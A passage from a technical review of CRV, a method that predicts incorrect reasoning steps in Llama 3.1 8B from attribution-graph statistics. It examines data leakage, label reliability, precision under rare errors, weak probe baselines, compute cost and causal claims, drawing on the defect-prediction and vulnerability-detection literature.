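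For a fair comparison, a researcher would train a probe and CRV on the same arithmetic steps, check that both work there, and then test both on GSM8K and Boolean problems. The researcher would include probes on single tokens as well as on averages, so that the choice of input doesn't put the probe at a disadvantage. Even a probe that transferred well between tasks couldn't be applied directly to another model, because the thousandth number in Llama's hidden state has no particular connection to the thousandth number in Mistral's. Someone would first have to learn a mapping between the two.

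### Small and older models

CRV and CodeCircuit each used a model from 2024, with about 8 billion and 2 billion parameters respectively. Most of the attention studies also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Dahlem and colleagues' most detailed experiments included GPT-2, from 2019. These choices are understandable because the methods need full access to the model and a great deal of computation. A lot of work remains to extend this research to the much larger systems that people now rely on for difficult reasoning.

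Jalilifard and colleagues' detector was weakest on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model and the largest model in this group of studies. It still achieved AUROCs of 73.5% to 81.7% across two datasets and two sampling settings, compared with 79.3% to 85.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. The two models differ in both size and reasoning style, so either could explain the weaker results. The detector was also tested on factual answers, not reasoning steps.

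Zhao and colleagues avoided advanced reasoning models because searching and backtracking would obscure the simple calculations they wanted to study. Such a model might take a wrong step as a trial and later abandon it. Llama's single attempts give a detector no training examples of an error followed by a correction, or of a correct step that begins by rejecting an earlier one. The first transfer test on a reasoning model should therefore score abandoned attempts separately from mistakes that reach the final answer.

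## Leakage and unreliable labels

The CRV classifier trained on arithmetic scores 92.47 on arithmetic and 57.04 on GSM8K. The change of task may explain only part of this drop. The arithmetic score may also have been too high, either because the training data contained information about the test steps or because the labeling left out the hard cases.

### Forms of leakage

Leakage is information available in training or evaluation that would not be available in real use, and that inflates the score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields, including medicine, genomics and software engineering, and counted 329 affected papers. They distinguish eight types of leakage, six of which matter here:

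| Form | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | The same item is in both the training and the test data |
| Related items | Training and test items share a source, such as two tissue images from one patient |
| Future information | The model learns from data later than the items it is tested on |
| Selection on test data | The researcher picks features by how well they do on the test items |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives away the answer, such as a blood-pressure drug used to predict high blood pressure |
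| Unrepresentative test data | The test leaves out cases that the claim covers, such as borderline diagnoses |

The other two are having no separate test set and preparing the training and test data together, for example by using both to fill in missing values.

Choosing the best of many statistics by their test scores can produce a respectable score even when none of them predicts errors. Suppose a researcher has 55 useless statistics and a test set with 50 errors among thousands of correct steps. Each statistic's AUROC will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the statistics are independent, the best of the 55 will score about 59% on average. Choosing a threshold on the test data can similarly inflate accuracy, as with Noël's proofs.

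Kapoor and Narayanan count related items across training and test sets as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same relations. For example, a detector meant for new patients needs a test on new patients, but one that will only monitor a single patient does not.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed studies of civil war prediction. Every paper that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression had leakage, and correcting it largely removed the advantage. They note that nobody could have found these errors without the code and data.

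### Contaminated defect data

For years, much of the research on defect prediction relied on 13 public datasets from NASA. In 2011, Gray and colleagues cleaned all 13, removing 6% to 90% of the recorded values, depending on the dataset. Repeated records were a major problem because a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Shepperd and colleagues reported in 2013 that two public versions of the NASA data differed, so two papers could name the same dataset but use different data.

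Two unrelated three-line functions can easily have the same values on every code metric, so a repeated record is not necessarily a copied module. CRV's statistics include many averages of continuous quantities, so exact repeats should be rare and near-repeats are the greater concern.

Training data can also leak information from the future. Tan and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable for models that predict whether a change to a program will introduce a bug, because random splits train the model on changes made after the ones it has to predict. A later change may even be the fix for the bug in question. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2018 review by Tu and colleagues, which found leakage of future information in 11 of 58 software engineering papers.

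Labels can be wrong even when the split is sound. In 2013, Herzig, Just and Zeller read more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects. About a third of the reports filed as bugs were something else, such as requests for new features. As a result, an average of 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. A model trained on such labels partly learns to predict which files people ask to have changed.

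### Vulnerability detectors on cleaned data

Language models that look for security flaws in code are a more recent example. Ding, Fu and colleagues examined the datasets behind more than ten such detectors in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). They counted how many vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data, and compared this with manual checks of whether functions labeled as vulnerable really were.

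| Dataset | Test functions copied from training | Vulnerable labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 12.7% | 25.0% |
| CVEFixes | 18.9% | 51.7% |
| CodeXGLUE | 0.6% | 24.0% |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% | 60.0% |
| PrimeVul | 0.0% | 86% to 92% |

When developers fix a security flaw, they often change nearby functions in the same commit (a saved set of changes). Most of these datasets mark every changed function as vulnerable, which causes most of the label errors.

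Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul as a replacement. They removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing. They labeled a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function the fix changed, or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. They also sorted the functions by date, trained on the oldest 80% and tested on the newest 10%, and kept all functions from one commit on the same side of the split. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, so a random split can put one of these fixes in the training set and another in the test set.

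The 7-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 68.26% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead, it scored 18.05% there. The 18.05% score is the fairer comparison because the model was trained and tested on the same dataset.

Copies can explain only part of the BigVul score. A model that found every copied function and no others would have a recall of 12.7% and, even with perfect precision, an F1 of about 23%. The labels probably matter more. If three-quarters of the functions labeled vulnerable were not, a model that predicted the labels well must have learned something other than vulnerability, perhaps what code in a security fix usually looks like. F1 also falls when positives become rarer, and only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions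 are vulnerable, so leakage alone does not explain the drop.

PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, which share at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2 labeled both functions correctly in 2.3% of the test pairs and called both harmless in 88.3%. These results are for models from 2024, but *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares newer detectors on the same pairs. A similar test for CRV would pair the wrong step, 7 * 14 = 98, with the right one, 14 + 7 = 21, after the same first step. A good detector would flag only the wrong step.

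Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. Nine in ten papers in this field ask whether a single function is vulnerable, but in almost all cases nobody can tell without seeing how the rest of the program calls it. A high score on such data must therefore come partly from something other than detecting vulnerabilities. In the version published in 2025, they add that classifiers can score highly using word counts alone. This objection applies less to CRV, because its graphs and its judge both take the problem and the earlier steps into account.

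### Steps of one problem on both sides of the split

Zhao and colleagues split their synthetic data at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They do not say whether they split by step or by whole problem. They released their code with a guide that covers the graphs and statistics, but users must supply their own classifier, for which the guide recommends the Python library scikit-learn. Scikit-learn's standard splitting function shuffles individual rows regardless of which problem they came from, though the library also has functions that keep groups of rows together.

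It is even less clear how GSM8K was split. Zhao and colleagues write only that they used the official test set, which has 1,319 problems. The model's reported accuracy of 75.82% matches 1,000 correct answers out of 1,319. The dataset's 8,737 steps come to 6.6 per problem, which is plausible for one solution each. All the GSM8K steps therefore seem to come from the official test set. If so, Zhao and colleagues must have split that set again to train a classifier.

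Call two steps from the same problem siblings. If a problem has *m* steps and each goes into the training data with a probability of 80%, the chance that a test step has at least one sibling in training is

$$1 - 0.2^{\,m-1}$$

Under a step-level split, the chance that the training data contains another step from the same expression as a test step is 80% for expressions with two steps, 96% for three and 99.2% for four. Arithmetic expressions average about four steps (155,434 steps from 40,000 expressions), so nearly every test step would have a sibling in the training data.

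Sibling steps, which come from the same solution, share the problem text and some of the earlier steps, so their graphs will tend to be similar. A classifier could recognize the problem and reuse a sibling's label. On CRV's data this would hurt accuracy, because each solution ends at its first error, so an incorrect step's siblings are all correct. Suppose a solution has two correct steps followed by an incorrect one. If the incorrect step is in the test set, reusing a sibling's label would mark it correct. If the second step is in the test set and the incorrect one is in training, reusing the incorrect step's label would cause a false alarm. A detector that relied only on siblings' labels would have an AUROC slightly below 50%.

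The classifier is also too small to memorize many problems. Zhao and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings, which limit gradient boosting to 100 trees with at most eight leaves each. A random forest can memorize more, because by default its trees grow until they fit the training data. If CRV does benefit from siblings, perhaps by learning what is normal for a given problem, the effect should be easiest to find in the random forest, which had a much higher AUPR on arithmetic than gradient boosting.

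CodeCircuit is more exposed to leakage because its labeling rule almost always gives neighboring lines the same label. Apart from isolated syntax errors, copying the previous line's label would be wrong at most once per program. CodeCircuit does not describe how its lines were split between training and testing. If individual lines were shuffled, a classifier could score well by recognizing programs, without detecting any errors.

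Selection on test data is a smaller worry for CRV. Zhao and colleagues tried drawing the graph before and after each step and adopted the later position because it scored better. The later position raised the AUROC on Boolean problems from 68.66 to 75.87. The Boolean test set has only about 50 incorrect steps, so luck could account for some of that difference. The arithmetic test set has several times as many, and the gain there was 6.5 points, which is too large to come mainly from choosing between two options.

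### Repeated sums and templates

Grouped splitting, which keeps each problem on one side of the split, would remove siblings but not repetition between problems. Every arithmetic problem uses single-digit numbers, so 5 + 9 = 14 appears in many of them. Addition, subtraction and multiplication allow 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 calculations on two digits, or about 1,100 if negative digits are included. If each of the 40,000 expressions starts with one of these 1,100 calculations, each calculation will start about 37 problems on average. Boolean problems repeat even more, since "and", "or" and "not" allow only ten basic operations on True and False.

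CRV's classifier does not receive the text of a step, but its statistics could still reveal what kind of calculation the step contains. Llama probably gets 5 + 9 right almost every time and makes more mistakes on products such as −9 × 54. If the two kinds of calculation produce different numbers of active features or different levels of confidence, the classifier can learn that one kind is less likely to be wrong. It would then rank steps by difficulty, which predicts errors but does not show that anything went wrong in a particular step.

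Templates could have a similar effect. A template is an expression with its numbers removed, so (7\*((5+9)+7)) becomes □\*((□+□)+□). If the model often multiplies too early on this template, the training data will contain many examples of the same mistake. Three operators allow 5 bracketings and 27 choices of operators, which gives 135 templates for 10,000 expressions. Ten operators give about a billion templates, so whole templates would almost never repeat. Most of the model's failures are on the longer expressions, where only fragments of a template are likely to repeat.

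A researcher could hold out different things together to test how much each kind of repetition matters:

| Held out together | What the classifier can no longer reuse | What can still recur |
|---|---|---|
| All steps of a problem | The problem text and its earlier steps | Sums and templates |
| All problems containing a given fragment, such as □\*((□+□)+□) | That arrangement of operators and brackets | Sums such as 5 + 9 |
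| All steps with a given calculation | That calculation | Templates |

If the AUROC stayed near 92 in all three tests, repetition would not explain CRV's arithmetic result. If it fell only when fragments were held out, the classifier would have learned to recognize certain expressions that cause the model to make errors. That might be enough for someone whose new problems come from the same generator, but it would not support a claim about faulty reasoning in general. Once a researcher has the 55 statistics for each step, these tests require only a different data split and a few minutes of training, with no new graphs.

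### Agreement between annotators

Four of CRV's authors checked the labels by annotating about 700 steps from 100 Boolean and arithmetic expressions, with at least two of them reading each step. They oversampled incorrect steps because errors are rare. Two humans agreed on 87.3% of the steps, and the humans' consensus agreed with the judge, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on 84.1%.

Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because most steps are correct and most annotators say so. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

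$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same share of "incorrect" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 between humans and 0.26 between the humans and the judge.

These figures allow a rough reconstruction. If both annotators in each comparison called the same share of steps incorrect, that share must have been about 12%. Out of every 1,000 steps, the labels would then divide like this:

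| | Both say incorrect | Only one says incorrect | Both say correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 62 | 127 | 811 |
| Human and judge | 43 | 159 | 798 |

When one human marks a step as incorrect, another human agrees about half the time, and the judge agrees about a third of the time. An annotator who marked every step as correct would agree with the humans on about 88% of the steps, more than the judge did.

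Zhao and colleagues argue that the low kappas may underestimate agreement, as kappa can when one label is much more common than the other. They add that 87.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.75 if the labels were evenly balanced. However, the annotators often disagreed on the rare labels, which matter most here.

Their other reason is stronger. The vast majority of the disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake, and the final data contain no such steps, so the final labels are probably much better than a kappa of 0.26 suggests. They do not report agreement on the remaining steps, so we cannot tell how much better the labels are.

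### Errors that the filter removed

For the synthetic datasets, Zhao and colleagues wanted the highest-quality labels possible, so they kept a step only if the judge and a program gave it the same label. This filtering removes many mistakes that either method makes alone. They acknowledge that it also makes incorrect steps rarer in the data, because ambiguous ones are more likely to be dropped.

The loss appears to be large. Each solution with a wrong final answer should contain a first incorrect step, unless the model simply failed to finish. The number of wrong answers follows from the model's accuracy at each difficulty level, and can be compared with the number of steps labeled incorrect:

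| Dataset | Solutions with a wrong answer | Steps labeled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | About 3,900 | About 250 |
| Arithmetic | About 9,250 | About 1,870 |
| GSM8K | 319 | About 580 |

If all the generated expressions went into the datasets, the datasets include only about a fifth of the first errors in arithmetic problems and about a fifteenth of those in Boolean problems. Even if Zhao and colleagues used only half the expressions, most of the errors are missing.

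The program's method helps explain this. After each step, it prompts Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write out what remains of the expression, then checks whether this still has the same value as the original. Suppose the model wrongly evaluates "True and False" as True, and so reduces "(True and False) or True" to "True or True". Both expressions are true, so the program accepts the step. With only two possible values, this will happen often. If the judge marks the step as wrong, the two labels disagree and the step is dropped. In arithmetic, a wrong expression seldom has the right value, so more of the losses probably come from errors the judge missed.

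Kapoor and Narayanan describe the same problem in autism research, where one study left out borderline cases. These are often the hardest to diagnose, so leaving them out of the test makes a classifier look better than it would in a clinic. CRV's AUROC of 92.47 likewise applies to arithmetic errors that were clear enough for both methods to catch. If these were a fifth of all errors, and CRV's AUROC on the rest were 60%, its AUROC on all of them would be

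$$0.2 \times 92.47 + 0.8 \times 60 = 66.5$$

The 60% is invented, and CRV might do just as well on the missing errors. Humans could label a sample of the dropped steps, and the existing classifier could then score them.

The program may also have affected which correct steps remained. It keeps a correct step only if the model restates the expression properly straight afterwards, and CRV's graph describes what the model computes at almost the same moment. Dropping the correct steps that fail this test would make the two classes easier to tell apart. This could explain why drawing the graph after the step helped on the two datasets labeled this way but not on GSM8K. A simpler explanation is that finished arithmetic and Boolean steps reveal more than finished steps in a word problem. The selection of steps would no longer depend on the model's restatements if the program tracked the expression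 itself.

Cutting solutions off at the first error also uses information that a user would not have. In practice, a detector that misses an error scores every later step, including correct calculations on wrong numbers, and CRV's scores do not cover those steps. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of how errors begin, but a detector for everyday use would need testing on complete solutions.

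### Labels from a single judge

For GSM8K, the labels came from the judge alone, because a program can't always check a step written in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues say they reviewed many of these labels by hand, but give no agreement figure. The kappas come only from Boolean and arithmetic problems.

The judge marked about 580 GSM8K steps as incorrect, at most one per solution, but only 319 solutions had a wrong answer. So at least 260 of the marked steps, or 45%, are in solutions that reached the right answer. Some may be real mistakes that the model later corrected or that did not affect the result, and others may be correct steps that the judge mislabeled.

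The judge's false alarms could make CRV look worse than it is. If all 45% were really correct steps, and the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the graph statistics, CRV's measured AUROC of 70.17 would imply a true AUROC of about 87%. But the judge may be more likely to mark long or complicated steps as wrong, and these also have distinctive graphs. In that case, CRV's score would partly reflect how well it predicts the judge's mistakes, and its true AUROC could be lower than 70.17. Santilli and colleagues found the same two effects in hallucination detection. A few hundred careful human labels would show which effect is larger, and people could feasibly recheck all 580 steps.

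CodeCircuit's labels all come from GPT-4o. He et al. did not run the code, and they report no check against human annotators. They warn that the reliability of a language-model judge "is bounded by the evaluator's own reasoning priors". Code is much easier to check than a word problem, and every task in MBPP comes with test cases. Running these would label whole programs rather than individual lines, but it would expose many bad labels. GPT-4o should seldom have marked a line as wrong in a program that passes all its tests, and it should have marked at least one line in a program that fails any of them.

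## Rare errors, weak baselines and what the scores are worth

Even with perfect labels, a user could not work out from an AUROC how many warnings to expect or how many would be false. Both numbers depend on how common errors are, and errors are rare in CRV's data.

### From scores to alarms

If π is the share of incorrect steps, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

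In CRV's arithmetic dataset, 1.2% of steps are incorrect, so 10,000 steps contain about 120 errors. With the threshold set for 95% recall, CRV flags 114 of them. It also flags 37.09% of the 9,880 correct steps, or about 3,660 false alarms, so only 3% of the flagged steps are actually incorrect. The table repeats the calculation for the other datasets.

| Per 10,000 steps | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Boolean |
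|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect steps | 120 | 660 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 114 | 627 | 19 |
| False alarms | 3,660 | 7,440 | 7,900 |
| Precision | 3.0% | 7.8% | 0.2% |

CRV has its highest precision on GSM8K, where its AUROC is lowest, because errors are more common there. Flagging GSM8K steps at random would give a precision of 6.6%. On arithmetic, reaching 50% precision at the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 37% to about 1.2%.

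The labeling filter seems to have removed about four-fifths of the first errors on arithmetic, so errors would be more common in actual use than in the filtered data. If CRV detected the removed errors as well as it detects the remaining ones, its precision would rise to about 13%.

AUROC doesn't reflect any of this, because it stays the same when only the error rate changes. If the arithmetic test set contained ten copies of every correct step, CRV's AUROC would still be 92.47, but it would raise ten times as many false alarms, and its precision would fall from 3% to 0.3%.

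AUPR depends on the error rate, so it can't be compared between datasets. CRV's AUPR is 28.92 on arithmetic, 14.3 on GSM8K and 0.97 on Boolean problems, while the chance levels are about 1.2, 6.6 and 0.2. Dividing by chance doesn't fully solve the problem, because a perfect detector would score 15 times chance on GSM8K and 500 times chance on Boolean problems. Within the arithmetic task, AUPR generally rose for every method as Zhao and colleagues added operators, because harder problems contain a larger share of incorrect steps. Most AUROCs stayed level.

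### When low precision is acceptable

A reviewer who works down a ranked list can stop long before reaching 95% recall. If CRV's arithmetic scores followed two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 92.47, the false positive rate at 95% recall would be 35%, close to the real figure. Under the same assumption, a threshold that caught only half of the errors would flag about 270 of the 10,000 steps, and 60 of those would be incorrect, a precision of 22%. Someone collecting errors to study would find them far faster this way than by reading steps at random.

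Whether a warning is worth checking depends on the cost of a missed error relative to a false alarm. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, used such a ratio to compare 26 ways of predicting defects across projects. One of the scores was

$$\text{cost} = \frac{FP + 15\,FN}{\text{all modules}}$$

where *FP* is the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of missed defects. The literature puts the cost of a defect found after release at 15 to 50 times that of extra review, and Herbold chose the lowest value.

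Treating every module as defective had an average cost of 0.53 on one collection of software and 0.72 on the other. The best-ranked trained model, which Liu and colleagues had optimized for this kind of cost, averaged 1.30 and 0.82. It was the only trained model to rank above the rule of treating every module as defective, and it did so on only one of the two collections.

With this formula, flagging everything costs less than flagging nothing whenever more than 1 in 16 modules (6.25%) are defective. In Herbold's two collections the shares were 34% and 17%. Applying the formula to CRV's steps gives a different picture:

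| Cost per step | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Flag everything | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| CRV at 95% recall | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On arithmetic and Boolean problems, a user with this cost ratio would do better to flag nothing than to run CRV at 95% recall. On arithmetic, the problem is the choice of threshold. At 50% recall, the bell-curve model gives a cost of about 0.11, which is lower than the cost of flagging nothing. At 95% recall, CRV would beat flagging nothing only if a missed error were more than 32 times as bad as a false alarm on arithmetic, and more than about 400 times as bad on Boolean problems.

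Herbold also measured the share of defects a reviewer would find in the first 20% of the code. Nine trained approaches tied for first place with the trivial rule, and all nine used a classifier that gave nearly every module the same label. Herbold put the smallest modules first among those with the same prediction, so the trivial rule in effect ranked modules by size, and it found about a third of the defects.

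The ranking of approaches by cost had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their ranking by AUROC and three similar scores. Herbold suspects that the models were too weak, and that better ones would do well on both cost and these scores. Until a graph classifier is that good, its AUROC is a poor guide to whether it saves work.

### How few errors the scores rest on

Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They can be estimated with the Hanley–McNeil approximation, which assumes that the steps are independent and that the scores have a particular shape. When correct steps vastly outnumber incorrect ones, the standard error of an AUROC of *A* with *n* incorrect steps is about

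$$SE \approx A\,\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{(1+A)\,n}}$$

The Boolean test split has roughly 50 errors. With *A* = 0.7587, that gives a standard error of 0.04 and a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, from 68% to 84%. On arithmetic, with about 370 errors, the interval is only 2 points either way. If Zhao and colleagues also held out a fifth of the GSM8K steps, that test had about 115 errors and an interval of 5 points either way.

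CRV's 17-point lead over the best baseline on Boolean problems is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Its 7.6-point lead on GSM8K is less certain, since the interval for the difference would be 7.7 points either way if the two methods' sampling errors were independent. Both methods scored the same steps, which usually makes such a comparison more precise, so resampling the data and recalculating both scores each time would give a better estimate of the interval. Each resample should draw whole problems, because steps from the same problem are not independent.

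FPR@95 and AUPR are even less stable than AUROC when errors are rare. With 50 errors, 95% recall allows two misses, so the third-lowest-ranked error alone determines the FPR@95. When Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on chat data, the Boolean FPR@95 fell from 79% to 67%, while the AUROC changed by less than 0.2 points. One error at the top of the list adds 1/50, or 2 points, to the AUPR. The random forest's Boolean AUPR of 4.49, against 0.97 for gradient boosting, could therefore come from two or three incorrect steps that happened to rank at the top.

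*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives an example of how much a small test can mislead. Kirin tested whether hidden states improve on length and confidence as predictors of wrong answers in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. In the first test on logic questions, the hidden states raised the AUROC by 14.1 points, but only about 19 of the test answers were wrong, and the interval ran from 0.4 to 29 points. On 510 new questions, the gain was 9.5 points, with an interval of 3.8 to 15.7.

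Software engineers often leave out such intervals too. In *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found at least one of nine common problems in all but one of them. Of the 83 papers where it was relevant, 32 reported how much their results varied. Just under 60% used a score that shows whether a classifier beats guessing. CRV does better on this last point, because Zhao and colleagues report AUROC and include a dummy classifier.

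### The hidden-state probes

The two probe baselines should be CRV's strongest competitors, since they are also trained classifiers with access to the model's internals, but their AUROCs are only 53% to 56%. Zhao and colleagues picked the layer for each probe that did best on a small validation split. On two of the three datasets, Boolean problems and GSM8K, this was layer 0, the token embeddings, for both the logistic probe and the neural-network probe. An embedding depends only on the token itself, so the average embedding of a step is a crude word count, with no information about the problem, the earlier steps or the order of the words. The probes on these two datasets therefore had access only to the step's vocabulary, and didn't test whether the model's computation predicts errors.

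Hidden states almost certainly contain more information than the probes' scores suggest. On arithmetic, the probes score about 54, while Energy scores 76.45 using only the logits, which the model computes from the last token's final hidden state. The layer search may have missed that state, because it numbered the embeddings as layer 0 and stopped at 31, one short of the last layer's output. Averaging over the step is probably not the main problem, since a probe on the last token alone did slightly worse.

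Overfitting is another possible cause. The logistic probe has 4,096 inputs, compared with CRV's 55, and the Boolean training data contain only about 200 errors. With so few examples, choosing a layer on a small validation split could also be close to random. Kirin's probes reduce the risk of overfitting by compressing the hidden states before classification and penalizing large weights.

Other researchers have had much better results with probes:

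- For the neural-network probe, Zhao and colleagues searched settings similar to those in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025). There, probes could predict whether a reasoning model's next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it.
- *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) shows how much the type of probe matters. On three-digit sums, a linear probe could not recover the first digit of the model's answer at any layer. Three other types did far better, and their accuracy rose through the layers.
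- Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, predicted wrong final answers to competition problems from the last token of each solution.
- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a less familiar label: whether copying one hidden state from a chain of thought into a prompt without one makes the model give the right answer.
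- *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) covers the task closest to CRV's, the detection of wrong steps, in answers to medical questions.

| Probe | Model | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Wrong step | 53–56% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong final answer | 81% |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* | Llama 3.1 8B | Whether a copied state yields the answer | 84% (mean of 25 tasks) |
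| *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* | Models for medical questions | Wrong step | About 82% |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT | Correct final answer, from the first 48 tokens | 76% |

These figures suggest that 53% to 56% is not the limit of what hidden states can reveal, and CRV's margin over "gray-box" methods may largely reflect the weakness of the probes it was compared with. They don't show that a better probe would beat CRV, because the tasks and labels differ. Whole answers are also easier to learn from than steps because more of them are wrong. Llama got 54% of Yuan and colleagues' problems wrong, while only 0.2% to 6.6% of the steps in CRV's data are incorrect.

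### Difficulty, position and text

High probe scores need the same scrutiny as CRV's. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, 8.9% of steps in the first fifth of a chain were wrong, compared with 46.0% in the last fifth. If the error rate rose evenly in between, a step's position alone would predict errors with an AUROC of about 69%. The researchers also shuffled the labels among the steps of each question, which breaks the link between each step and its label but keeps the number of errors per question. The probe's AUROC was still about 60%, so part of its score could come from recognizing questions on which the model makes many mistakes.

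Yuan and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, also suggest that problem difficulty matters. Their probe had an AUROC of 95% across 200 problems. They then generated 12 solutions to each problem, and using the probe to choose one gave a correct answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A probe that mainly detected hard problems would produce this pattern, because difficulty doesn't distinguish between solutions to the same problem. But difficulty doesn't explain everything, since wrong solutions tended to get higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem.

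Kirin measured difficulty directly. On 1,164 logic questions, token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted wrong answers about as well as a probe on the hidden states did. But the probe scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time.

A text-only classifier is a useful control only if it is strong enough. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals its errors from the text, because their probe reached 79% and a text-only classifier reached 59%. But they trained that classifier on weighted word counts from the first step of each solution, which can't represent whether a calculation follows from the previous one. Kirin instead fine-tuned a language model to read the same text as the probe, and it did about as well as the probe. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly conflict, but Kirin's kind of comparison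 is fairer.

CRV has only one of these controls, the separate arithmetic tests at each number of operators. Besides the baseline trained on length and position, Zhao and colleagues could add a fine-tuned text classifier and a difficulty score, such as the share of wrong answers when the model solves the same problem many times. The embedding probes suggest that a step's vocabulary alone predicts little, which counts slightly in CRV's favor.

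### Who runs the comparison

Researchers usually know their own method better than the ones they compare it with. In *Researcher bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) examined whether such differences between teams affect results in defect prediction. They collected 600 results from 42 studies, converted them to a common score and measured how much of the variation each factor accounted for. The research group accounted for 31%, the dataset for 11%, the code metrics for 5% and the type of classifier for 1.3%, although most of the studies had set out to compare classifiers.

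In *Comments on “Researcher Bias”*, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) objected that research groups tend to reuse the same data and metrics. Of the 23 groups, 13 had used only one family of datasets. If a group always works with an easy dataset, its high scores could come from the group or the data. The analysis assigns the variation they share to whichever factor comes first. In the results on Eclipse alone, the choice of metrics mattered more than the group.

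Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) replied in *Authors’ Reply to “Comments on ‘Researcher Bias’”* that the Eclipse results were only 21% of the total. Among the 351 results on NASA data, research group accounted for 21.2% of the variation and classifier for 4.9%. They agreed that "research group" probably stands for other things, such as expertise and preferred methods of analysis. The 31% figure is therefore too uncertain to use as an estimate of bias, but both analyses show that a published difference between methods can depend on choices that have little to do with the methods.

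The team that invented CRV also produced the evidence on it. There is no sign that they neglected the probes, since they searched 1,920 settings for the neural network and left CRV's own classifier at its defaults. Differences in expertise could still have affected the results. Shepperd and colleagues recommend joint studies, in which specialists in each method run their own, and blind analysis, in which the analyst doesn't know which results belong to which method. For CRV, a team that specializes in probes could train them on the released data and submit scores for a hidden test set.

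### What a graph has to compete with

Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes orders of magnitude more compute than methods based on logits or hidden states. Yuan and colleagues report the compute and AUROC of several simpler checks on Qwen2.5-3B. Using the probability of the written text takes no extra compute and reached 68%. Sampling five solutions and comparing their answers takes five times the generation and reached 82%. The probe needs one forward pass.

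Running a second model is also likely to take less computation than building a graph. A judge with 70 billion parameters needs about nine times the computation of Llama 3.1 8B to read the same text, while a CRV graph can require more than 4,000 backward passes. Even if each backward pass took only a tenth of the computation of a forward pass, the graph would need over 40 times as much as the judge's reading.

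The judge that labeled CRV's data was given the correct final answer in its prompt, which a user's judge would not have. CRV should therefore be compared with a judge that isn't given the answer, with both scored against careful human labels. If that judge outperformed CRV, a practical user would have little reason to compute graphs, unless the two methods caught different errors.

Two of CRV's three datasets don't even need a judge, because a few lines of code can evaluate an arithmetic or Boolean expression exactly. Running code can also do much of CodeCircuit's task. Testing a short Python program takes a fraction of a second, and a failed test is much stronger evidence of a bug than a warning from a detector with an AUROC of 80%. Tests don't show which line is at fault, so a graph classifier could still help to rank the lines of failing programs by how likely they are to be wrong. One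 way to measure this is to score CodeCircuit only on failing programs and compare it with ordinary debugging tools.

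## Whether the statistics describe the cause of the error

A graph classifier would be more useful for debugging if its warnings also showed what had gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues believe that CRV's warnings do. They corrected two wrong steps by changing single features, and they call this "closed-loop evidence" that CRV's structural signatures are "causally implicated in errors". Their argument has four parts:

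1. The classifier flags a step as incorrect.
2. A feature in that step's graph is unusually active or unusually weak.
3. Changing that feature corrects the step.
4. The graph signature therefore reflects the cause of the error.

The first three could be true even if the fourth is false, because the classifier receives 55 summary numbers and no information about what any feature represents.

### Three corrected errors

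| Task | Wrong output | Change to the model | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7\*((5+9)+7)) | 7 \* 14 = 98 | Multiplication feature set to zero | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| (-(5+(4\*9))) | -1 - 41 = -42 | Multiplication feature amplified | -1 \* 41 = -41 |
| Binary search | high = mid | "Greedy matching" feature set to zero | high = mid - 1 |

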